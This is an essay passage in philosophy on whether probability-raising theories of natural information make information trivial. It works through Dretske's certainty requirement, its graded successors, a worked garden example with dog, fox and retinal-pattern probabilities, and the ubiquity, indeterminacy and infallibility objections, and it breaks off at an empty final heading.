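# The trivialization problem for probability-raising accounts of information

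## From certainty to probability in theories of natural information

Natural information is what one state of the world indicates about another independently of any convention. Smoke indicates fire, tracks in the snow indicate deer, and a patient's spots can indicate measles. The philosopher Paul Grice contrasted such cases with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full only because people have adopted that signal. Philosophers want a theory of natural information largely because they hope it will help explain how thoughts come to be about things. If brain states carry information the way smoke does, that explanation might not have to assume a mind that already interprets them.

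Much of the work since 2000 explains natural information in terms of probability. On a probability-raising account, a state B carries information about a condition X (any state of affairs, simple or compound) when X is more probable given B than it is otherwise, or P(X|B) > P(X). The trivialization problem is that this requirement is very easy to satisfy, because a single state raises the probability of a great many conditions. If the state carries information about all of them, the account seems unable to determine what the state is about. Philosophers adopted such a permissive account because an earlier theory was far too strict.

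### Dretske's demand for certainty

Fred Dretske proposed the strict theory in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) restates the central definition. A signal r carries the information that an object s has the property F exactly when P(s is F | r and k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of fuel given the reading is 1. The second condition excludes anything that was certain without the signal. Dretske also requires the probabilities to rest on a lawful dependence, so if two telephones ring together by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other.

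Dretske sets the required probability at 1 because a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would let a signal carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both. If each had a probability of 0.91 and the two were independent, their joint probability would be about 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 would also violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The probability of B given C and the probability of A given B could each be 0.91 while the probability of A given C was below 0.9. He also ties information to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

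The obvious complaint is that real signals almost never meet the standard. In *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, Suppes (1983) gives the example of a Geiger counter. No counter in a real experiment is fully efficient. Physicists expect some clicks without a particle and some particles without a click, and it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. Suppes is also willing to give up the xerox principle. Copying introduces errors, so information decays along a chain of copies, and he thinks a theory should allow for that.

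Dretske replies that we always compute such probabilities against a background we hold fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, or a prankster could interfere with the leads, but an engineer who counted every such possibility would find only noise. Dretske calls the stable background "channel conditions" and sets the probability of their failing at 0. He compares this to our use of the word "empty", since no refrigerator is ever empty if dust and molecules count as things. He concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

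I think the reply works for broken springs, but it does much less for everyday misfires.

 

Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, grants that a doorbell's intact wiring may count as a channel condition. But children who ring the bell and run away are an ordinary part of the world in which doorbells work, and they keep the probability of a visitor, given a ring, below 1. If defenders of the certainty requirement also counted the absence of such children as a channel condition, they could rule out any false alarm by stipulation, and the requirement would be easy to meet.

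### Three graded definitions

The successors to Dretske's theory keep the comparison of probabilities and drop the requirement that the higher one be 1.

Nicholas Shea gave one version of the probability-raising account in *Consumers need information* (2007). On his account, a type of state R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason and within some region D of space and time, the chance of C is greater when R occurs than when it does not. The requirement of a common natural reason, such as C causing R, rules out accidental correlations.

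Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, compare the same two probabilities, holding that a signal B carries natural information about a condition X only if P(X|B) > P(X|not-B). As worded, this makes probability raising only a necessary condition for carrying information, which would not trivialize the account, since a theorist could add further requirements. But they also write that signals carry information about anything with which they reliably correlate, and Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, reads them as intending probability raising to be sufficient too.

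Scarantino's later theory separates two quantities that Dretske's definition had run together. A signal carries *incremental information* about a condition, relative to background data d, if and only if it changes the condition's probability: P(X | B and d) ≠ P(X | d). A rise is positive information and a fall is negative information. The *overall support* for the condition is simply its posterior, P(X | B and d). Dretske had asked for a rise and a posterior of 1. Scarantino lets the two come apart, so that a signal can raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and still leave the condition very unlikely. He thinks Shea's wording misleads in such cases, because "carries the information that C obtains" suggests that the signal settles the matter. (His account of a signal's full informational content reports both quantities for every state of the source.)

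These definitions use different baselines for comparison, which changes the size of the gap but not which conditions pass. Shea compares the probability of X given B with its probability given not-B, as do Scarantino and Piccinini, whereas Scarantino compares it with the prior, P(X). The prior is a weighted average of P(X|B) and P(X|not-B), so as long as B is neither certain nor impossible, P(X|B) exceeds P(X) exactly when it exceeds P(X|not-B).

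Scarantino and Shea disagree about whether accidental correlations carry natural information. Suppose that every coin in a certain man's pocket happens to be silver, and that the background data include this fact. Learning that a coin came from the pocket then raises the probability that it is silver. Scarantino counts this as natural information, though unreliable, since a copper coin would not have turned silver on entering the pocket. Shea's definition excludes it, and Scarantino allows that a theory of representation may have to exclude it too.

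The probabilities in these definitions must be objective, meaning that they do not depend on what anyone happens to think, though the authors disagree about whether they are chances or the degrees of belief that given data make rational. They are also relative to a domain or a body of data. For example, a footprint may be strong evidence of quail in one forest but weak evidence in another, where pheasants leave the same print.

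### What raising is, and how to measure it

Probability raising is easily confused with frequent co-occurrence. Stegmann illustrates the difference with an example in which B occurs on 20% of the occasions when A does. If B never occurs without A, then A raises the probability of B from 0 to 0.2. If B also occurs on 20% of the occasions when A is absent, A makes no difference to the probability of B, though the rate of co-occurrence is the same. Even if the rate were 70%, A would make no difference if B were just as common without it.

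Animals respond to whether one event raises the probability of another. Stegmann describes Robert Rescorla's experiments, in which rats heard a tone and received electric shocks. The rats formed the strongest association when shocks followed 40% of tones and never came otherwise, and one nearly as strong when shocks followed 20% of tones and never came otherwise. When the probability of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, they hardly learned to connect the two. This is good evidence that probability raising matters to learners, but it does not show that information consists only of probability raising. Stegmann notes that learning also depends on surprise and on which kinds of stimuli a species readily associates.

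Probability raising is symmetric, meaning that B raises the probability of X exactly when X raises the probability of B. By definition P(X|B) = P(X and B) / P(B), so P(X|B) > P(X) is equivalent to P(X and B) > P(X) × P(B), which stays the same when X and B are swapped. On a probability-raising account, then, if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries information about smoke, and a state in the middle of a causal chain typically carries information about its effects as well as its causes.

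Shea writes of "chance", but the accounts need conditional probability in the evidential sense. Helen Beebee observes that causes and effects are evidence for each other, but that counterfactual analyses of causation depend on effects not raising the chances of their causes. For example, smoke at noon does not change the chance, at eleven, that a fire will start. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* similarly clarifies that a signal "changes" the probability of a state in the sense that the conditional probability differs from the unconditional one, and that the signal need not act on the state.

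Probability raising is not transitive, however. If a card is drawn from a full deck, its being a spade raises the probability that it is black, and its being black raises the probability that it is a club from 1/4 to 1/2. But its being a spade lowers the probability that it is a club to 0. Suppes expected information to fade along a chain, but on a probability-raising account the first fact in a chain can also lower the probability of the last.

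The size of a rise in probability can be measured by the difference, P(X|B) − P(X), or the ratio, P(X|B) / P(X). Suppose that over 1,000 evenings in a valley, there is smoke on 80, fire on 50, and both on 40. The prior probability of fire is 0.05 and its posterior probability given smoke is 40/80, or 0.5, so the difference is 0.45 and the ratio is 10. Scarantino uses the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, often called pointwise mutual information, which is about 3.3 bits here. The logarithm is positive when B raises the probability of X, negative when B lowers it, and zero when B leaves it unchanged.

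In the other direction, fire raises the probability of smoke from 0.08 to 0.8. The ratio is again 10, since it is always the same in both directions, but the difference is now 0.72. The measures can also rank conditions differently. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 has a larger ratio than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 (2 against 1.8) but a far smaller difference (0.01 against 0.4).

### Carrying information and having content

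A state's content is what it represents, which must be the case for the state to be correct. Carrying information is a much weaker relation than representing. In Dretske's example, a man called Herman says that he will not come to a party. His remark means only that he will not come, and it is false if he turns up, but it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host and that he can speak English.

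The clearest difference between the two is the possibility of error. For Dretske, information cannot be false, while a belief can. Scarantino and Piccinini reach a related result by appealing to probability. When a child rings the bell and runs away, the ring still carries information *about* a visitor's being there, because it makes a visitor more probable, but it does not carry the information *that* a visitor is there. The probabilistic claim is true even though the doorstep is empty, so there is no error. Stegmann points out that Shea's definition fits this account less well, because if a single ring inherits the information that a visitor is present from rings in general, that information is sometimes false.

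*New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* similarly distinguishes correlational information, which it calls ubiquitous, from information with conditions of correctness, which it calls much rarer. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that the presence of natural information shows only that a resource is available, not how a system comes to use it to represent anything. *Use and usability* (2026), however, describes a minimal concept of representation on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On that concept, a state that carries information about several things represents all of them.

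Dretske accepted that a signal carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. But these pieces are nested, each following from another by logic or law, which gave him some hope of picking out the most specific. If any rise in probability is enough, the conditions need not be nested. In one of Scarantino's cases, fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and that of flu from 0.1 to 0.1001, so it carries positive information about both. Smoke over a farm can raise both the probability that only the barn is burning and the probability that only the house is, though at most one of these can be true. The inequality picks out every condition whose probability the state raises, but gives no reason to choose among them. A theory of content that relies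 on the inequality alone cannot determine which of these conditions the state is about.

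## How many conditions a single state makes more probable

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober describe a type of perceptual belief that dogs, distant foxes and certain states of the retina each cause. By adding invented numbers to their example, we can count the conditions that a single state makes more probable and see why there are so many.

Suppose someone regularly looks out over a garden. There is a dog in it on 10% of occasions, a fox at a distance on 5%, and neither on the other 85%. A certain pattern of activity occurs on the observer's retina with probability 0.9 when there is a dog, 0.4 when there is a fox, and 0.02 when there is neither. An internal state B depends only on this pattern, and occurs with probability 0.95 when the pattern is present and 0.01 when it is absent. The garden gate is open on 5% of occasions, and on half of those there is a dog. The gate has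 no other influence, so when there is no dog, a fox is as likely with the gate open as with it shut.

The overall probability of the pattern is (0.10 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.4) + (0.85 × 0.02), or 0.127. The probability of B is (0.127 × 0.95) + (0.873 × 0.01), or about 0.1294. When there is a dog, the probability of B is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.01), or 0.856. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a dog given B is therefore 0.10 × 0.856 / 0.1294, or 0.662. The same method gives the other posteriors.

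| Condition | Prior | Posterior given B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal pattern | 0.127 | 0.933 | 7.34 | 0.806 |
| Dog or fox | 0.15 | 0.811 | 5.41 | 0.661 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.662 | 6.62 | 0.562 |
| Open gate | 0.05 | 0.175 | 3.50 | 0.125 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.099 |

On a probability-raising account, B carries information about all five conditions. The ratio and difference measures both rank the retinal pattern highest and the fox lowest, but they differ on whether B raises the probability of "dog" more than that of "dog or fox". On both measures, B raises the probability of an open gate more than that of a fox, even though a fox can produce the retinal pattern by itself and an open gate can do so only by letting in a dog.

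### Conditions that mention the state itself

B raises the probability of everything it entails that was not already certain. For example, B entails that either B occurs or it is raining in Lisbon, so the posterior of this disjunction is 1. If the probability of rain is 0.3, independently of B, the disjunction's prior is 0.391. The difference of 0.609 is larger than the difference for the dog. The disjunction also meets the two probability requirements in Dretske's definition, a posterior of 1 and a prior below 1, so it would meet them even without the move from certainty to probability.

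B also raises the probability of every condition that entails B, unless that condition is impossible. If X entails B, then "X and B" is equivalent to X, so P(X|B) = P(X) / P(B), which is greater than P(X) because P(B) is less than 1. For example, B raises the probability of "B occurs and it is raining in Lisbon" from 0.039 to 0.3. The ratio is 1/P(B), or 7.73, which is higher than the ratio for the retinal pattern. No condition can have a higher ratio, because P(X|B) / P(X) equals P(B|X) / P(B), and P(B|X) cannot exceed 1.

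We can join any condition to B with "and" or "or", so the number of conditions of this kind is unlimited. But they seem contrived, and a theory of content could exclude them by requiring a perceptual state to be about something that can cause it. Roche and Sober exclude B itself from the candidates for this reason. The remaining ways to find many conditions that a single state makes more probable do not depend on mentioning B.

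### Causes, effects and their correlates

In the chain from the open gate to the dog, to the retinal pattern, and then to B, each link makes the next more probable. Probability raising is not transitive in general, so concluding that B raises the probability of every earlier link requires a further premise.

The premise is about screening off. A condition C screens off X from B when, once we know whether C holds, X makes no further difference to the probability of B. The retinal pattern screens off the dog from B in this sense, because B depends on the dog only by way of the pattern. When C screens off X from B, the following equation holds:

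P(X|B) − P(X) = [P(C|B) − P(C)] × [P(X|C) − P(X)] / [1 − P(C)]

Roche and Sober take this formula from Tomoji Shogenji, who published it in 2003. Roche outlines the proof in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. It begins by splitting P(X|B) and P(X) according to whether C holds. Because of the screening off, P(X|B) equals P(X|C)P(C|B) + P(X|not-C)P(not-C|B). P(X) equals P(X|C)P(C) + P(X|not-C)P(not-C). Subtracting P(X) from P(X|B) gives [P(C|B) − P(C)] × [P(X|C) − P(X|not-C)], and the second bracket equals [P(X|C) − P(X)] / [1 − P(C)]. If B raises the probability of C and C raises the probability of X, both factors are positive, so B raises the probability of X.

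The table confirms this. The pattern raises the probability of a dog from 0.10 to 0.709, a difference of 0.609. The formula then gives 0.806 × 0.609 / 0.873, or 0.562, which matches the table. One step further back, a dog raises the probability that the gate is open from 0.05 to 0.25, and the formula gives 0.562 × 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.125, which also matches. The steps can continue for as long as the chain does. If a broken latch makes it more likely that the gate is open, and affects B only in that way, then B raises the probability that the latch is broken. The differences tend to shrink with each step, but they never reach zero.

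The argument can fail without screening off, as it did for the playing cards. The fact that a card is black does not screen off its being a spade from its being a club, because a black card is a club with probability 1/2, but a black card that is a spade is a club with probability 0.

The argument also works under a weaker condition than full screening off. Roche proves that it is enough if B never lowers the probability of X once we know whether C holds, so that P(X|B and C) is at least P(X|C), and P(X|B and not-C) is at least P(X|not-C). In one of his examples, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour has bought a Ferrari. Even if she is wrong about the make, her report makes it more likely that the car is a sports car. The garden example is similar. "Dog" does not screen off B from "dog or fox", because if there is no dog, B still raises the probability of a dog or fox from 0.056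 to 0.441. This increase is compatible with Roche's condition, so B is still guaranteed to make "dog or fox" more probable.

The proof does not depend on the direction of causation. If a dog in the garden makes it more likely that the dog next door will bark, B raises the probability of barking, even though the barking does not help cause B. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out that activity in the photoreceptors of the eye raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, but also that it is sunny, that the person is awake, and that the shops are open. Open shops neither cause this activity nor result from it. The two are correlated because both are more common by day, and daylight can serve as C in the formula.

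A state can also make a condition more probable through two negative links. Suppose that a dog keeps the neighbour's cat off the lawn, that the cat keeps the sparrows off, and that the dog affects the sparrows only through the cat. B then lowers the probability that the cat is on the lawn, and the cat lowers the probability of sparrows. The product of the two negative factors in the formula is positive, so B raises the probability of sparrows. *Transitivity and partial screening off* states the general point that, when there is screening off, positive support is transitive and negative support is not. We can therefore find conditions that B makes more probable by tracing the effects of what it makes less probable as well as what it makes more probable.

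### Irrelevant conjuncts and disjuncts

Suppose that someone in another town tosses a fair coin when B occurs. The coin has nothing to do with the garden, but B still raises the probability that there is a dog in the garden *and* the coin lands heads, from 0.05 to 0.331. B also raises the probability that there is a dog in the garden *or* the coin lands heads, from 0.55 to 0.831.

Philosophers of science know the first half of this as the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It arose for a theory of evidence on which an observation confirms any hypothesis that entails it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) explain in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* that adding any further claim to the hypothesis leaves the entailment intact, so the observation confirms the enlarged hypothesis too. Bayesian theories of confirmation replace entailment with probability raising. The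 observation then doesn't always confirm the enlarged hypothesis, because it may count against the added claim, but it still does so when the added claim is irrelevant.

Hawthorne and Fitelson count Z as an irrelevant conjunct to X, with respect to B, when P(B|X and Z) = P(B|X), meaning that once we suppose X, adding Z doesn't change the probability of B. If B raises the probability of X, it also raises the probability of "X and Z". B raises the probability of X when the ratio P(B|X) / P(B) is above 1, and the ratio for "X and Z", P(B|X and Z) / P(B), has the same value because Z is irrelevant.

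Their definition is weaker than one Fitelson proposed two years earlier, which required Z to be independent of X, of B, and of their conjunction. The open gate doesn't meet that requirement, because it makes a dog five times as likely. But given a dog, the open gate doesn't change the probability of B, so it is an irrelevant conjunct under the later definition, and B raises the probability of a dog with the gate open from 0.025 to 0.165.

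However, it is not enough for Z to be independent of X and of B separately. Suppose that in 100 cases X and B occur together 30 times, each occurs alone 20 times, and neither occurs 30 times. Let Z hold in 5 of the cases with both, all 40 with exactly one, and 5 with neither. Z holds in half of all cases, half of the X cases and half of the B cases, so it is independent of each. B raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.6. But "X and Z" holds in 25 of the 100 cases and only 5 of the 50 B cases, so B lowers its probability from 0.25 to 0.10.

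Fitelson's stronger condition is sufficient for disjunctions. If Z is independent of X, of B and of their conjunction, then B raises the probability of "X or Z" by [1 − P(Z)] times as much as it raises the probability of X. This is because the probability that neither X nor Z holds is [1 − P(X)] × [1 − P(Z)] before we take B into account and [1 − P(X|B)] × [1 − P(Z)] afterwards, so it falls whenever B raises the probability of X, unless Z is certain.

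*Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) sets out the worry that, given these results, B would support everything irrelevant to it. The argument's premises are that B supports "dog and heads" and that whatever supports a claim also supports everything the claim entails. B would then support "heads", and the same reasoning would apply to any other irrelevant conjunct. Fitelson rejects the second premise. B raises the probability of "dog and heads" but leaves the probability of heads at 0.5.

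That answer is right about probability raising. B can raise the probability of a condition while lowering the probability of something that follows from it. A fox and a dog are never in the garden together, so if there is a fox, there is no dog. B raises the probability of a fox from 0.05 to 0.149 and lowers the probability that there is no dog from 0.90 to 0.338. Roche discusses a possible case adapted from Dretske. Looking like a zebra makes an animal more likely to be a zebra, and a zebra is not a disguised mule. But it may also make the animal more likely to be a mule disguised as a zebra, since such a mule also looks like a zebra.

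The answer saves the account from saying that B carries information about everything. However, we cannot treat the surplus conditions as Dretske treated his, as consequences of a few specific ones, because the conditions that B makes more probable cannot be generated by inference from some of them. B raises the probability of "dog" and of "fox", but their conjunction is impossible. B also lowers the probability of "fox or neither", the condition that there is no dog, even though it follows from "fox".

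### How the measures treat compound conditions

When two conditions exclude each other, their posteriors add up, and so do their differences. The posterior of 0.811 for "dog or fox" is the sum of 0.662 and 0.149, and the difference of 0.661 is the sum of 0.562 and 0.099. But the ratio for the disjunction is an average of the ratios for its disjuncts, weighted by their priors, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them. Here that is (0.10 × 6.62 + 0.05 × 2.98) / 0.15, or 5.41.

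On the difference measure, adding an exclusive disjunct whose probability B raises always increases the score. On the ratio measure, adding one never takes the score above that of the best disjunct. This is why the two measures order "dog" and "dog or fox" differently. Adding a disjunct whose probability B lowers reduces the difference. For example, adding "neither" to "dog or fox" brings the difference to zero, since it was already certain that one of the three would hold.

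Conjunction reverses the contrast between the ratio and the difference. The one-line proof showed that an irrelevant conjunct leaves the ratio unchanged. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that it multiplies the difference by P(Z|X), the probability of the added conjunct given the original condition. Adding the coin halves the difference for the dog, from 0.562 to 0.281. Adding the open gate reduces it to a quarter of 0.562, because the gate is open on a quarter of the occasions when there is a dog.

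| Condition | Prior | Posterior given B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.662 | 6.62 | 0.562 |
| Dog and heads | 0.05 | 0.331 | 6.62 | 0.281 |
| Dog or heads | 0.55 | 0.831 | 1.51 | 0.281 |
| Dog and open gate | 0.025 | 0.165 | 6.62 | 0.140 |
| No dog | 0.90 | 0.338 | 0.38 | −0.562 |

The ratio measure is particularly bad at distinguishing a condition from the same condition with extra details added. If a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning replaced the coin, the ratio for "dog and winning ticket" would still be 6.62. Once the retinal pattern is present, the dog, the fox and the gate make no further difference to B, so the pattern with a fox and an open gate, for example, has the same ratio as the pattern by itself, 7.34.

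Hawthorne and Fitelson offer the shrinking difference as a solution to the problem of irrelevant conjunction. They accept that evidence supports the enlarged hypothesis but argue that it supports the original one more. They get the same result with a third measure, the likelihood ratio, P(B|X) / P(B|not-X), which falls from 17.6 for "dog" to 9.4 for "dog and heads". Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that such solutions do not hold on every measure and that they reduce the conflict with intuition without removing it. If any rise in probability is enough for carrying information, these solutions also leave the number of conditions a state carries information about unchanged. The difference for "dog and heads" is smaller than for "dog", but it is still positive and is larger than the difference for "fox".

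Comparing posteriors instead would be a mistake. Hawthorne and Fitelson point out that evidence can lower the probability of one hypothesis and raise that of another, yet leave the first more probable. In the garden, the probability that there is no fox is 0.851 given B, higher than the 0.662 for a dog. But the probability of no fox was 0.95 before B, so B counts against it.

### Counting the raised conditions

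To count the conditions that a state makes more probable, we can start by dividing the possibilities into n cells, exactly one of which must obtain and each of which has some chance of doing so. Every condition that we can state in terms of these cells corresponds to a set of them, and there are 2^n such sets. The empty set corresponds to an impossible condition and the set of all cells to a certain one, which leaves 2^n − 2 conditions that might or might not hold.

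The 2^n − 2 conditions come in pairs, each condition with its negation. The probabilities in a pair sum to 1 both before and after we take B into account, so if one rises, the other falls by the same amount. As long as B changes every probability, it raises the probability of exactly one condition in each pair, or 2^(n−1) − 1 conditions in total. That is 511 conditions with 10 cells and 524,287 with 20.

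If we describe the garden only in terms of dog, fox and neither, there are 3 cells, and B raises the probability of 3 conditions: "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox". Adding the presence or absence of the retinal pattern and the position of the gate produces 12 cells and 4,094 conditions that might or might not hold. B changes the probability of every one of these conditions and raises it for half of them, or 2,047. One of those 2,047 is that there is either a dog with the gate shut, or a fox with the gate open and no retinal pattern. This condition passes the probability-raising test, although nobody would propose that B is about it.

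The count depends on there being no ties, which are cases where B leaves the probability of X unchanged. Suppose that X and B each have a probability of 0.5. The probability that they occur together can then be anything from 0 to 0.5, but only 0.25 produces a tie. At 0.2501, B makes X more probable, and at 0.2499, it makes not-X more probable. In general, a tie requires P(X and B) to equal P(X) × P(B) exactly. The distributions that satisfy an equation like this have zero volume in the space of all probability distributions.

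We should be careful about what follows from that. The world does not pick its probabilities at random, and there may be good reasons for some of them to satisfy an exact equation. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes systems in which this happens reliably. In one example, a variable correlates substantially with every other variable in the system except the only one it directly depends on, with which its correlation is zero. A good thermostat produces a similar effect. The heating strongly affects the temperature of the room, but because it works harder when it is colder outside, the temperature hardly varies with how hard it works. (Zero correlation does not guarantee independence, so even here there may be conditions on one variable that raise the probability of conditions on the other.)

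Exact ties would not help much. Suppose that the coin in the other town is independent of everything in the garden. Combining its two outcomes with dog, fox and neither gives 6 cells and 62 conditions, of which 8 are ties, including "heads" and "tails". B raises the probability of 27 of the remaining 54, compared with 3 before we added the coin. If a condition is not independent of B, B raises the probability of either the condition or its negation, and if it is exactly independent, combining it with conditions that B raises produces more conditions that B raises.

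### The crud factor

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion from data. In large surveys of people, almost everything seems to correlate, at least slightly, with almost everything else. Psychologists call this the "crud factor", a term associated with Paul Meehl. Orben and Lakens (2020) trace the history of the idea in *Crud (Re)Defined*. Their definition, quoted in *The regression trap*, is that in correlational research, causal structures connect all the variables and produce real, non-zero correlations between them in any dataset.

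These small correlations are real. If they were due to chance in sampling, they would tend to disappear in larger samples. *The Crud Factor*, a page with an interactive simulation, points out that a larger sample only makes the estimate of this background dependence more precise. Significance tests therefore do little to screen out these correlations. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* notes that with 400 or more participants, small correlations will often be statistically significant, so a researcher can tell a respectable theoretical story about almost any of them.

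*Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* collected correlations from the literature and found that the middle 95% of the statistically nonsignificant ones ranged from 0 to 0.21 in absolute value. On average, these nonsignificant correlations were larger than they would have been if the true correlations were all zero. According to the paper, this might reflect the crud factor, or the hypothesis of no correlation might be correct in only some of the studies. Published correlations are also a poor guide to the correlation between two conditions picked at random, because researchers choose which variables to measure, usually because they expect some connection.

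Such correlations can arise without any direct causal links. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) simulates a large population whose members have many yes-or-no features. No feature causes any other, but a single hidden cause makes them all correlate. As with the photoreceptors and the shops, but on a larger scale, each feature raises the probability of the hidden cause, which raises the probability of all the rest. An investigator then tries to isolate the direct association between two features by using regression to remove the influence of 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the others. Any direct association the investigator measures is spurious, because the simulation contains none.

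Orben and Lakens find that researchers widely misunderstand the idea and often use it to dismiss effects that are statistically significant but tiny. They think it needs more work before it can be a useful concept, and their definition covers only correlational research. The evidence therefore does not establish that every state of the world raises or lowers the probability of every other condition. It does suggest that, in at least one well-studied domain, we should not expect exact independence by default.

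The number of *strong* connections a state can have is limited, however. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that a large number of variables cannot all correlate highly with the same outcome unless they also correlate with each other. If the variables do not correlate with each other, the squares of their correlations with the outcome cannot add up to more than 1. At most 4 such variables could have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, though 100 could have a correlation of 0.1.

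B has a correlation of 0.93 with the retinal pattern and 0.72 with the dog. The squares of these correlations add up to 1.39. The sum could not exceed 1 if the pattern and the dog were uncorrelated, but they have a correlation of 0.77 with each other. A state can therefore be strongly correlated with many conditions if they are closely related, such as links in a causal chain or overlapping disjunctions. If the conditions are uncorrelated, the state's typical correlation with them must weaken as their number grows.

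## Whether carrying information about many things is a defect

That a single state raises the probability of thousands of conditions is a mathematical result, and it becomes an objection only with further premises. Critics who call probability raising trivial may mean any of three things. The ubiquity charge is that every state carries some information, so carrying information does not set any state apart. The indeterminacy charge is that each state carries information about so many things that it is not about any of them in particular. The infallibility charge is that if a state's content is the disjunction of everything that can cause it, the state can never be false.

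### Ubiquity

Artiga and Sebastián raise the ubiquity charge against theories that explain mental representation by information alone. Such a theory might explain why some brain activity represents a vertical line and not a circle, but they doubt that it could explain why the activity represents anything at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any state with causes or effects raises the probability of something.
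2. If raising a probability is enough for carrying information, any such state carries information.
3. Most such states do not represent anything.
4. So carrying information is not what makes a state a representation.

The premises are hard to deny. *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann 2023) illustrates the point with mutual information, the average of the pointwise measure over every combination of two variables' values. Biologists have used it to measure how closely the honeybee's waggle dance depends on where food is, and cosmologists to measure how closely a galaxy's shape depends on its surroundings. Mutual information does not reflect the fact that the dance, unlike the galaxy's shape, evolved to guide other bees.

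However, the conclusion is about representation. To use it against a theory of information, a critic would have to add that a property everything has cannot explain anything. Mass is a counterexample, since every stone has some mass and differences in mass explain a great deal. Similarly, the amount of information matters even where nothing represents anything. Mann describes Kelly's theorem about a receiver who relies on a cue, such as the position of the sun. The mutual information between the cue and the state that matters for the receiver's success is an upper limit on how much the receiver can gain by using the cue. The theorem holds whether or not the cue evolved to communicate anything.

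Only the general claim that a state carries *some* information is nearly empty. The claim that B carries information about a dog could easily have been false, since at most half of the conditions that might or might not hold pass the test.

### Indeterminacy

Artiga and Sebastián introduce the indeterminacy charge by describing a "naive" theory, on which a state represents a condition if and only if it raises that condition's probability. Activity in the photoreceptors would then represent the open shops as well as the light striking the retina. The argument against the naive theory is:

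1. A single state raises the probability of a great many conditions.
2. If raising a probability is what determines content, all of these conditions have an equal claim to be the state's content.
3. They cannot all be its content.
4. So raising a probability is not what determines content.

The third premise does not require every representation to have exactly one content, and Artiga and Sebastián think that some have several. But the conditions can exclude each other, as the dog and the fox do. If B represented that both were there, it could never be correct.

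Some of the competing candidates lie along one causal chain, as the retinal pattern, the dog and the open gate do. Philosophers often call the difficulty of choosing among them the distality problem, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that this name covers two different faults. A theory may be indeterminate, failing to single out one link in the chain, or it may consistently single out the wrong link, usually one too close to the state. They call the second fault the "wrong distality attribution problem". Probability raising by itself has only the first fault, because it does not single out any link. Its indeterminacy also goes beyond distality, since the open shops are not on the chain from the sun to the eye.

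### Infallibility

The classic source for the infallibility charge is Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, a discussion of theories like Dretske's. Fodor begins from the fact that beliefs can be true or false. The belief that it is raining is the belief whose truth depends on whether it is raining, so a theory of content has to say what each belief's truth depends on. Applied to the garden, his disjunction problem looks like this:

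1. A state's content is whatever its occurrences reliably depend on.
2. If dogs and foxes both cause B, occurrences of B depend on "dog or fox" more reliably than on "dog".
3. So the content of B is "dog or fox", and B is true when a fox causes it.
4. The same reasoning adds every other cause of B to its content, so no occurrence of B is false.

Dretske tried to make room for error by distinguishing the learning period from the time afterwards. The learning period fixes a state's content, and misrepresentation is impossible during it. Afterwards, a fox can trigger the "dog" state by mistake. Fodor replied that a fox would also have triggered the state if one had turned up during the learning period, so the learner had acquired a state that depended on "dog or fox" from the start.

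Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, finds the same structure in theories on which a symbol means X if it is a law that Xs cause the symbol. Several properties can each be lawfully connected to one symbol. Mariano adds that several symbols can also be lawfully connected to one property, which creates a second disjunction problem, this time about symbols.

Fodor's argument carries over only partly to probability raising. Changing the content from "dog" to "dog or fox" does not remove all error, because the probability of "dog or fox" given B is only 0.811. On the other 19% of occasions when B occurs, there is no animal in the garden. B lowers the probability of "neither" from 0.85 to 0.189, so the account as it stands gives us no reason to add that condition to the content.

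But each false alarm has a more specific cause. Suppose that whenever the retinal pattern occurs without an animal, a shadow has produced it. B raises the probability of such a shadow from 0.017 to 0.125, and adding it to the disjunction reduces the error from 19% to about 6%. The remaining errors occur when B fires with no animal and no pattern, perhaps because of a disturbance in the brain, and B raises the probability of that disturbance too. Adding all the causes to the disjunction eliminates the errors.

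The result is even worse if we do not limit the disjuncts to causes. Suppose a lottery unrelated to the garden has a million tickets, one of which must win. B raises the probability that either there is a dog, or there is no animal and ticket 1 wins, because the second disjunct is so unlikely that it barely affects the total. The same is true of every other ticket. Together with "fox", these conditions cover every possibility, so the disjunction of *all* the conditions that B makes more probable is certain to be true, whether or not B occurs.

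### The reply that information is not yet content

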